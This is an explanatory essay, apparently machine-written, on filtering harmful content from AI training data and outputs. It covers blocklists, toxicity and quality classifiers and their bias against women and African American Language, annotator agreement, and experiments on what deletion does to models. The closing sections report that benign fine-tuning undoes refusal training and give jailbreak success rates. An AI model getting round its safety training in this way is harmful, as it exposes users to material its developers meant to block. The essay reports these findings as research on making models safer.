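# Automated Content Moderation and Human Moral Judgment: What Should Be Removed from AI Training Data and Outputs

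## Where removal happens and what counts as harm

Automated content moderation, in AI development, is the use of software to decide what a model may learn from and what may pass between the model and its users. Most of these models are language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word, or part of a word, across a very large collection of documents. The collection is too large for staff to read, so developers leave most deletions to word lists and classifiers. People who look at the same material often decide differently. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the public web. The writer, apparently a reviewer, calls "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen" the strongest characters and sees the second as a portrait of the activist Sylvia Rivera. "Dyke" is a reclaimed slur, an insult that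 members of the group it targeted now use among themselves in solidarity or pride. Automated systems flagged the sentence for removal, but the people who labelled material for the study would keep it.

### Two points of removal

Suppose that sentence sits on a page in Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages that goes back to 2007. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail what can happen to it next, starting with several steps that have nothing to do with harm. The Dolma dataset is an open collection of three trillion tokens (words and parts of words) for training language models, and most of it comes from Common Crawl. A program first estimates the language of each page and keeps the page only if English scores 0.5 or more, which alone removed 61.7% of the data. The same software strips out paragraphs that recur across many pages,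 mostly headers and menus. These early steps reduced the data from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. The pipeline then drops duplicate pages and applies rules of thumb about quality, one of which deletes any paragraph that does not end in a punctuation mark.

The next step filters for harm. Two toxicity classifiers, models that learned from human labels to score how likely a text is to be abusive or offensive, score each sentence on the page, one for hate and the other for sexual and similar material. The software deletes any sentence that scores above a set threshold and keeps the rest, so the review could lose only its line about the drag queen. This first removal point is the pretraining filter, a rule or classifier that deletes material from the data before a model trains on it.

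The second point of removal comes when the model is in use. A guardrail, which is a separate model or service, checks the user's question, the model's draft answer, or both against a harm taxonomy. This taxonomy is the list of categories, such as hate or privacy, that the guardrail's developers built it to detect. The three guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues audited each return a verdict of safe or unsafe, together with one or more categories. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, has a third verdict, "controversial", for cases that depend on context or policy. The product can then withhold the answer. If the drag-queen sentence got past the filter and a model later produced something like it, a guardrail could still stop it.

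A user who gets a refusal usually knows that something is missing and can rephrase the question or complain. The developer can adjust or replace the guardrail without changing the model. When material is deleted before training, the model has less information about some subject, and the user cannot tell whether a filter removed the material or the web never held much of it. Developers' documentation seldom helps the user find out. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that most developers do not release their filtering scripts. For ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a harm filter.

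Undoing such a deletion generally means putting the text back and training again, which takes a lot of computation. Soldaini and colleagues tested their filtering decisions by training a small, 1.2-billion-parameter model after each one. Even at that size, they didn't have enough computing power to finish the runs, so they stopped each at 150 billion tokens, a twentieth of the corpus.

An output guardrail may have as wide an effect as a training-data filter, though it is much easier to correct. A single blocked answer affects one exchange, but a guardrail that blocks a kind of sentence will do so in every exchange where it comes up, for every user of the product.

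### Harm and offence

Both kinds of removal rest on a claim that the material does harm, but people use that word in several ways. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, defends an account that goes back to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. "Harm" can mean a setback to an interest, which is something in which a person has a stake, or it can mean a wrong done to a person. Feinberg required both. A thief who takes a laptop harms its owner, who loses control of her property and perhaps the means to work. In Feinberg's contrasting case, a person so frail that a sneeze could knock him over would suffer a setback, but the sneezer would not wrong him.

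Cohen concedes that the definition leaves hard cases. One bears directly on deletion, because deciding whether an interest has been set back requires knowing where it stood before. Cohen imagines a boater who turns away from a drowning swimmer. Some hold that the boater sets back the swimmer's interests; others reply that the swimmer was already in a bad way and that the boater merely fails to advance those interests. A similar question arises when a filter removes many of a group's mentions. The group has lost something relative to the raw web, but not relative to a training set in which no developer owed it a place. Critics of filtering use the raw web as their baseline, usually without giving the argument that this choice probably needs.

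Offence is a state of mind in the person who encounters the material. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) reproduces Feinberg's list of its forms, which includes disgust, shocked sensibilities, irritation and embarrassment. These states do not hurt, but everyone dislikes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* gives the example of a shopper who comes across a naked stranger in a mall and may suffer offence but nothing worse. Feinberg thought that serious offence could justify a prohibition, with lighter penalties than for harm, but only after weighing its intensity, the social value of the speech, how easily people could avoid it and several other factors. He would not ban any book under this test, because an offended reader can stop reading.

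How easily people can avoid offensive material matters a good deal when deciding whether to remove it from training data or from outputs. A sentence in a corpus of three trillion tokens offends almost no one there, because nobody browses the corpus. The case for deleting it as offensive has to rest on a later answer that shocks a user who neither requested nor expected it. A guardrail filters outputs that a possible reader is closer to seeing, though that reader has often requested the material.

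The remaining two terms come from research on fairness in machine learning and concern groups. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) starts from Su Lin Blodgett's definition, under which a system causes representational harm when it shows some social groups in a worse light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites image searches for "doctor" that returned more men than women. Such results might not annoy the user at all, but they cause harm by affecting people's beliefs about women and, through those beliefs, women's standing in society.

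Allocative harm (also called "allocational" harm) is the unfair denial of opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or housing. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes systems that cause representational harm by making women invisible as leaders and in prestigious professions, and allocative harm by contributing to unfair hiring. According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), representational harm often contributes to allocative harm, but it can also be harmful in itself, as when people use a stereotype to justify oppression.

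Stranisci and Hardmeier apply "allocative" to the underrepresentation of groups in data, but this fits more naturally under Blodgett's definition of representational harm, which includes failing to recognise that a group exists. Under her definition, a filter can cause the kind of harm its developers want to prevent. If it deletes demeaning sentences about a group and removes enough harmless ones with them, the group starts to disappear from the data.

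### Considered judgments and quick labels

Whether a deletion prevents more harm than it causes is a moral question. In practice, developers rely on labels from people to answer it, and some labels deserve more trust than others. John Rawls called a judgment "considered" when it is made in conditions where a person's moral capacities are likely to work without distortion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* condenses these conditions to ability, opportunity and desire: the judge should be reasonably well informed, not be frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the result.

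Rawls had set a stricter test twenty years earlier, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). The case must involve a real conflict of interests. The judge must have inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to put their side. The judge must feel certain of the answer, stand to gain nothing from it and be safe from its foreseeable consequences. Other competent judges, at other times, must have reached the same answer in similar cases. Finally, the judge must not have reached the answer by consciously applying an ethical principle.

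A crowdworker, someone paid to label short texts online, typically sees a sentence without the page around it, decides quickly, and hears from none of the people it concerns. Whether "dyke" is an insult in the drag-queen line depends on who is writing and for whom, and the worker can't tell either from the sentence alone.

A worker who follows a written policy also fails Rawls's last condition, which excludes judgments made by applying a rule. Rawls wanted to test principles against judgments, and a judgment that repeats a principle cannot test it. Likewise, if annotators apply a guardrail's harm taxonomy, their labels can show whether the guardrail follows the taxonomy, but not whether the taxonomy counts the right content as harmful.

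The audit's two annotators, linguistics students on an internship, fall somewhere in between. They too judged single sentences, but Stranisci and colleagues invited them to name the harm of keeping each item and the harm of removing it, which at least prompted them to consider both sides.

Rawls would discard judgments that people make with hesitation. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to discard a judgment before reflection has begun. His objection has some force for moderation, since an annotator who hesitates over a reclaimed slur may have understood it better than one who does not. A person can also have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly, as Rawls requires, and still be confidently, grossly wrong.

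### Errors and agreement

A toxicity classifier scores text, and a threshold determines which scores lead to removal. Soldaini and colleagues found that their filters removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content at a threshold of 0.4, and between 29.1% and 34.9% at 0.0004. Models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on standard tests. The team still chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left them with too little text, not because they had decided how hateful a sentence must be before it should be removed.

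Any threshold risks false positives, where a filter flags text that should stay, and false negatives, where it passes text that should be removed. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Over-flagging and under-flagging are false positives and false negatives judged against what people would keep or remove. By that standard, the drag-queen sentence is a false positive. An advertisement for webcam performers is a false negative, because it passed all four filters in the audit but annotators marked it for removal for treating sex workers as commodities.

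Stranisci and colleagues report that annotators would keep 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure is a share of the flagged text, whereas the false positive rate is the share of all the text that should stay that gets flagged. If a filter flags 100 sentences, 90 of them wrongly, in a collection where 9,900 sentences should stay, then 90% of its flags are mistakes but its false positive rate is under 1%.

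All of this takes the human verdict as given, whereas Rawls wanted to see competent judges agree before he would trust it. Raw agreement is a poor measure of that. In an invented example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, one observer answers "no" in 80 cases out of 100 and a second answers "no" every time. They agree on 80% of the cases, although the second observer's answers carry no information. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two judges beyond chance, corrects for this:

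κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their usual mix of answers but ignored the case. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so the two observers above score 0.

The audit's annotators agreed on 85% of their answers about removal, with a kappa of 0.46. Those two numbers fix the third:

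0.46 = (0.85 − c) / (1 − c)

0.54c = 0.39

c ≈ 0.72

Two people who ignored the sentences and chose "keep" or "remove" at random, as often as the annotators did, would have agreed about 72% of the time. Chance agreement is that high because both annotators usually chose "keep." If they did so at the same rate, that rate was about 83%. Random choices would then match on "keep" in 69% of cases (0.83 × 0.83) and on "remove" in 3% (0.17 × 0.17).

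Under the same assumption, both would keep about 379 of the 500 sentences they judged, both would remove about 46, and they disagreed on 75. The 85% agreement therefore comes largely from sentences that both would keep. Of the roughly 121 sentences that at least one of them would remove, they agreed on fewer than four in ten.

A kappa of 0.46 is "moderate" on the usual verbal scale, which the York guide reprints with a warning that it is only a guide. When one answer is rare, kappa can be low even for judges who are mostly right. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* includes another definition of chance, in which each judge tosses a fair coin. This sets c at 0.5 and raises kappa to 0.70 for the same 85% agreement. Under either definition, the annotators still disagree about 75 sentences, and a filter that copied one of them perfectly would be wrong about all 75 in the other's view.

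## How training-data filters decide and whose text they remove

The filters in common use check for particular words or for resemblance to other text, rather than measuring harm directly. A blocklist flags any text that contains a word on the list. A toxicity classifier estimates how closely a text resembles comments that people labelled abusive. A quality filter estimates how closely a text resembles writing the developer considers good, usually Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users recommended.

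One sentence from the audit by Stranisci and colleagues can go through all three. It describes how people examining a wart "scrape off a tiny bit of the rough skin" to reveal the small blood clots inside. The sentence is useful to anyone with a wart and seems unlikely to harm anyone.

### Blocklists

The best-known blocklist was used to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced C4, describes the cleaning rules. A program kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, and deleted every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets usually indicate computer code. It also deleted every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

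The rule is a simple look-up, with no score or threshold. Its stated purpose was to remove text unlikely to help with tasks such as translation and summarisation, not to prevent harm. The paper puts offensive language in this category along with source code and placeholder text.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was originally used to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A false positive in autocomplete removes one suggestion, but in C4 it removes a whole page. The wart sentence passes because it contains no listed word. But "sex" is on the list, so if the page also mentioned that some warts spread through sex, the program would delete the whole page, including the wart sentence.

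Dodge and colleagues published the first close audit of C4, along with a version of the dataset made without the blocklist step. That version has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million and 156 billion in C4. The blocklist removed under 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. Long erotic stories may explain some of that gap, but a long page on any subject is more likely to contain a listed word.

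The team sorted 100,000 pages deleted by the list into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The team also read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most were material the list was meant to remove, but 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these concerned same-sex marriage or dating.

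The audit found that the blocklist removed pages in some dialects at much higher rates than others. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations to assign each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

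Those labels are unreliable. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American Language (their term for the same variety) to read C4 pages that the same model had assigned to it. Among pages the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the readers found features of the dialect in 44.7%. Among those above 0.9, they found them in only 23%. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to a group of pages of which perhaps half are not in the dialect.

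Dodge and colleagues were probably right that the blocklist removes African American Language disproportionately. Deas and colleagues used a separate tool to detect 17 of its grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and every feature became rarer after the blocklist was applied.

Blocklists also miss a lot of offensive text. The readers found C4 pages with "fuk" and with swear words partly hidden by asterisks, neither of which matches a listed word. Text can also be hateful without containing any swear words.

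Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web text, but some developers still do. *Fietje* (2024), which describes a small Dutch language model, reprints a list that includes "zak", an ordinary word for a bag as well as an insult. The developer knew that some entries had innocent meanings but chose wide coverage because the project was adding training to an existing model rather than starting from scratch. That is a fair reason to accept some wrongly deleted pages, since the model had already learned from other text.

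### Toxicity classifiers

The classifiers that filter the Dolma dataset use FastText, a simple and very fast method of sorting text. FastText turns each word, and often each short run of words, into a list of numbers and averages the lists. It then uses a weighted sum of the averaged numbers to calculate a probability for each label. The classifiers were trained on the Jigsaw dataset of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which crowdworkers had given labels such as toxic, obscene and threatening.

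Dolma's filter was the only one of the four in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues to flag the wart sentence. The audit does not give the sentence's score or trace which words raised it. A plausible guess is that "blood", "skin" and "rough" turn up more often in threats and obscene comments than in arguments about how to edit an encyclopedia. Averaging discards most of the word order, so the classifier's score depends mostly on which words are present. Dolma's pipeline deletes single sentences, so it would remove the explanation and keep the rest of the page.

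Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic, taking into account how its words combine. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, developers used it in training Gopher and Gemini, two of Google's language models. Reading words in context helps, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of distinguishing a page about abuse from an abusive page, since the two share much of their vocabulary. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) addresses this by sorting harmful web pages into "topical" and "toxic" according to their intent, and presents a filtering model called HarmFormer.

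### Quality filters

A quality filter is a classifier trained to distinguish text that its developer considers good from pages drawn at random from Common Crawl. The good text may include Wikipedia articles, books, or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times. The filter then scores each new page by how closely it resembles the good text. OpenAI used this method for GPT-3, and several other developers later adopted it.

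The classifier is trained to distinguish reference texts from a random sample of pages, so nobody has to label any page as bad. The random sample contains plenty of good writing, and the classifier learns to give that writing low scores too when its vocabulary differs from that of the reference texts. A fluent racist essay in an encyclopedic tone could therefore score higher than a kind and accurate answer on a patients' forum.

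The audit did not include a quality filter, so it doesn't show whether one would remove the wart sentence. These filters usually score whole pages, so the result would depend on the surrounding text. A Wikipedia-trained filter would probably keep the sentence in a medical reference article but would be less likely to keep it on a chatty forum.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of training data, including some that don't score text, such as training only on trusted sources or excluding whole websites. They then rebuilt two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters, and compared all seven on equal terms.

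To see which people's mentions each filter removed, the researchers drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages from the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Software found people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample, with almost no variation between samples. The researchers grouped people by gender and by origin, where "post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. On average, each filter removed the following percentages of mentions:

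| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase slur list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText (Dolma) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality, OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

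Stranisci and Hardmeier stress that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. FastText removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men, and profanity-check, an open-source tool, at more than four times. But these ratios compare very small numbers. Of the roughly 22,000 mentions of Western women in each sample, FastText removed about 200, Perspective API about 29, and the C4 blocklist about 930. The OpenWebText quality filter, which removed mentions of women at a lower rate than mentions of men, removed about 7,300.

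Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. By the benchmark's own figures, the C4 blocklist would lower that share to 21.2%, and the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. Most of the imbalance was therefore already on the web, and the blocklist would add about a third of a percentage point. Quality filters are the main concern for the total amount of text about women that a model sees.

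An average for all women can hide heavy losses among women in particular occupations. Among the Western women whose mentions the lists and classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common in the unfiltered data. Among post-colonial women, "model" was likewise in the top five for removed mentions but not in the unfiltered data. Men's occupations hardly differed between the two. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such sentences isn't necessarily bad.

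The benchmark probably makes the blocklist look milder than it is. It deleted single sentences, whereas the C4 rule deletes the whole page. It also counted only people whom the software could match to Wikidata, so it doesn't cover private individuals or groups mentioned as groups. Stranisci and colleagues later extended the work to group mentions and found larger gaps.

The filters also flagged different sentences. The C4 blocklist's most common matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Some of the matches for "dick" were presumably men called Dick, since the sentences were chosen because they name people. The most common matches for HateBase, a list of slurs, included "slave", "blacks" and "dykes", but also "married to" and "of white". Among the classifiers, Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of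 the sentences that FastText flagged. Part of that difference comes from the cut-offs, since the researchers required a probability of 0.8 from the other two classifiers but used FastText's own labels unchanged. Still, a developer who swapped one of these two classifiers for the other would delete a largely different set of sentences.

The quality filters did worst at removing toxic text. The Wikipedia-trained filter kept 85% of all sentences and either 90.5% or 93.5% of those that the lists or classifiers had flagged as harmful (the paper gives both figures). The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Deleting 45% of the sentences at random would have left about 55% of the flagged ones, so the OpenWebText filter did worse than chance at removing them. Flagged text isn't always harmful, and many of the flagged sentences that remained may have been worth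 keeping. But a developer can't rely on a quality filter to remove harmful text. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What’s in the Box?*, had already found hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl even after filtering.

### Sixteen filters and African American Language

Many recent filters are more complex than the seven in the benchmark. The filter used to build FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, was trained on a large language model's ratings of how educational pages are. Others prompt a language model to rate each text. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including these, on African American Language and White Mainstream English, the variety common in newspapers and on Wikipedia.

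They took their texts from RedPajama-v2, a very large set of lightly filtered web pages. To find pages in each variety, they used the same tweet-trained model as Dodge and colleagues, but required a probability of at least 0.8. They put each filter's scores on a common scale and compared the averages. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave lower scores to African American Language, which makes it more likely to be deleted. Two of the other three use Wikipedia as their standard of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains so little African American Language. A filter's effects therefore can't be safely guessed from the text it treats as good.

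The team's own checks weaken this finding. In C4, their readers had found features of African American Language in fewer than a third of the pages that the model gave a probability of 0.8 or more of being in the dialect. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the texts classified as African American Language were keyword lists and pages full of rappers' names. A quality filter should score such pages low, so their low scores are not evidence of bias against the dialect. The team also compared average scores, not the number of pages each filter would delete.

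In a second experiment, the team compared three sources of African American Language, or of text that resembles it: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven filters scored the conversations above the other two, and twelve scored tweets above lyrics, so the filters treat kinds of writing differently. The experiment had no matching texts in White Mainstream English, so it cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of genre.

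Filtering only partly explains why so little African American Language reaches language models. In RedPajama-v2, before any heavy filtering, the model trained on tweets classified 0.18% of pages as African American Language. The share was 0.03% in FineWeb, a large web dataset, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset. Transcripts of everyday speech seldom appear online, so web crawls collect few of them.

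The three readers thought that about half of the C4 texts that passed the filters and had features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not look human-written, and some were posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things. Keeping more of these pages might therefore not give a model a better picture of how African Americans speak. The readers also judged 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes, but these two percentages are unreliable because the readers barely agreed with one another on the first question (a kappa of 0.19) and agreed no more than chance would predict on the second.

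### Filtering images by their captions

Developers of image models also filter by resemblance. DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets, starts from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web images with their original captions. One widely used filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the image and text match. The filter scores each pair by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and keeps the top 30%. Developers favour this cutoff because models trained on the remaining pairs do well on image-recognition tests.

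Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, ran this filter on a 12.8-million-pair version of the collection. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other common language, as expected, since CLIP learned from English captions. Pairs from websites in non-Western countries also passed less often.

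For gender, the team used Amazon's Rekognition software to label about 11,000 images that showed a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but a small gap has a larger effect when a filter removes most of its input. This filter kept little more than a quarter of the images, so male faces passed about 15% more often, which accounts for the change (1.42 × 1.15 ≈ 1.63). The C4 blocklist removed Western women at nearly twice the rate of Western men, but it kept over 95% of both, so the balance scarcely changed.

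Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this pattern, in which groups that are already scarce lose a larger share of their data. The pattern held for gender and for many languages, but not in every case. In a separate analysis that grouped faces by race, images in the Black group passed the filter most often, ahead of the much larger White group. The team also cautions that software guessed all of these attributes, and that some groups may appear more often on websites with carefully written captions, in which case the filter would be responding to the captions.

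DataComp had already run a filter for sexual and violent material before the CLIP step. Of about 400,000 image-text pairs whose websites the team could categorise, 4,104 came from sites that a commercial service classed as unsafe for work, and the CLIP filter kept about a quarter of these. It removed a larger share of the pairs with sexually explicit text, keeping only 11 of 211. The team estimates that filtering the full collection still leaves between 250,000 and 450,000 pairs with sexually explicit text.

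### What developers disclose

All of this research depends on published filters. Anyone can compare C4 with and without its blocklist, as Dodge and colleagues did, and as Deas and colleagues did for part of their work. Developers are rarely this open. Among the newer reports in Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, Google's report on its Gemma models mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content", and the report on Gemini refers to the company's own policies. A reader of either report could not rebuild the filter or work out whose text it removes.

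The survey cannot show whether developers' 2026 reports disclose more. Its final version appeared in March 2026, but the newest reports it covers date from 2024. Some developers publish research on filtering. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes an experiment in which it scored every document in a model's training data for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. It adjusted the threshold to trade safety against usefulness. Such an experiment explains a method, but it does not establish what a company deletes from the data used to train its products.

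Outside researchers continue to test the filters they can get. The June 2026 audit used four well-documented filters, including the word list that C4's developers adopted in 2019. The filters behind the most widely used commercial models may be more or less fair than these, but nobody outside the companies can check until developers release the filters or test results for them.

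## What deletion does to a model and what can replace it

Developers delete harmful text because they expect a model trained without it to behave better. The moral case for deletion depends on that expectation. If the expectation is wrong, a filter that discards medical advice and pages about same-sex marriage does harm without any benefit. Researchers have tested the expectation by training models that differ only in their data. The results depend on the kind of material deleted and on what the developer does to the model afterwards.

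### Toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They took a version of C4 without its blocklist, deleted the pages that Perspective API scored above a threshold, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest, repeating this at five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. Models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity, even after extra training on that task. Filtering also hurt their answers to questions unrelated to toxicity. The strictest threshold, which deleted 39% of the data, lowered average question-answering scores by 2.7%.

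Having less training data may account for some of that fall, but probably not much, since a quality filter that deleted 54% of C4 raised the average by 0.7%. The quality filter also made the models' output more toxic. This may be partly because its classifier was trained to recognize good writing using books, among other sources, and books contain plenty of swearing and sex. That can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the highest-quality text also made the output more toxic.

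The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on data filtered in the reverse of the usual way, by deleting the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity scores. A developer who wants a model to moderate content therefore has a reason to keep toxic text in its training data.

One weakness of the experiment is that it used Perspective API both to select the pages to delete and to score the models' output. If Perspective API wrongly rates a dialect as abusive, a model that has stopped producing the dialect will look less toxic.

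Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output in models right after pretraining, but developers now train most models further before release. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether toxic pretraining data makes that further training easier. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the data.

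Without any correction, the model trained on 10% 4chan data scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on prompts about minority groups, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on C4 alone. Activation steering reversed the order. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Researchers find how these lists differ between toxic and harmless text, then shift the numbers away from the toxic direction while the model writes. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 16.3 and the C4 model's only to 36.3. It also made both models worse at predicting ordinary web text by the same small amount.

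Li and colleagues explain this by overlap. A model has to represent more features of text than its lists have entries, so the directions for different features partly coincide. They define the entanglement of a feature *i* as its greatest overlap with any other feature *j*:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|

Each v is a direction of length 1. The value measures a feature's entanglement, and is 0 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of them reduced their entanglement. If toxicity is rare in C4, pushing against its direction will also disturb features with nearby directions. The direct evidence from the larger models is modest. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations detected toxicity about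 one percentage point more accurately when the models had been trained with 4chan data.

Other corrections gave mixed results. Fine-tuning on good answers left the two models with similar scores, 37.6 with 4chan data and 39.3 without. Training on pairs of better and worse answers produced a larger gap, with scores of 27.5 with 4chan data and 38.9 without. With steering, the benefit shrank once 4chan made up more than 10% of the data.

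All these figures come from one small model, and 4chan is among the most abusive text on the web. The figures are a reason to hesitate before deleting real abuse, but the case for keeping harmless pages that a filter flags by mistake does not depend on them.

### Unsafe images

Deletion has a clearer benefit for images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images. LlavaGuard, an automated judge, classed 96,000 (1.2%) of the original 7.94 million computer-generated images as unsafe for showing, for example, violence, nudity or weapons. The team removed all the unsafe images from one model's training data and duplicated them in the data for others. Each model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

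| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the team put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a smaller collection of one million, the rate of unsafe outputs was 26.2% instead of 20.6%. Removing the unsafe images did not measurably reduce image quality.

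The whole effect came from the hostile prompts. On the 1,000 safe prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, whatever its training data. This weakens the case for deleting images because they are offensive. That case depends on protecting users who see material they did not ask for, and deletion did not measurably help them, though it made the generator harder to misuse.

Deletion also worked better for some categories than others. The amount of nudity and sexual content in the output closely followed the unsafe share of the training data, but the amount of hateful and self-harm imagery had no significant link to it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model must be trained on nudity to generate it, whereas ordinary elements can combine into a humiliating scene.

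Even the model trained on no flagged images produced unsafe ones for 16.6% of prompts, and which images are flagged depends on the judge. The team ran four automated judges on the same 7.94 million images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% (about 96,000 images), ShieldGemma 1.72%, Stable Diffusion's safety checker 2.43%, and Llama Guard 3 12.76% (about a million).

The team then trained a model only on images that all four judges accepted. This excluded another 1.15 million images, most of which only Llama Guard had rejected, and lowered the unsafe rate by three points, to 13.6%. Removing the first 96,000 images had lowered it by four points. The team did not test how many of the 1.15 million images people would have kept, which partly determines whether the second step was worth taking.

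Two further results show the limits of deletion. Replacing the component that processes the prompt with one trained to suppress unsafe meanings lowered the unsafe rate from 16.6% to 9.6%, a larger drop than the strictest filter produced. When the team trained the cleanest model further on about 3,000 attractive, entirely safe images, its unsafe rate rose to 25.3%, probably because the model became better at realistic pictures of every kind.

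### Rewriting and marking

Further training can undo safety in language models too. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in the main comparison of *Safety Pretraining*. They scored educational web text for risk from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They then trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this, almost every attempt to get a harmful answer failed, whichever version of the text the model had started with. The team next trained the models on school maths problems, which contain nothing harmful, and repeated the attempts.

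| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a risk score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten risky text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus marks on unsafe text | about 8% |

Deleting everything risky made the model easier to attack than deleting nothing. Maini and colleagues think this happened because a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe material it has never seen. That is plausible, but the text left after deletion was also a smaller and less varied collection, which could also explain the result. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

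The improvement came from the text the team added. A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that put the subject in context. It turned text with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. It then rewrote those dialogues as articles about the ethics involved, listed as "moral education" in the table.

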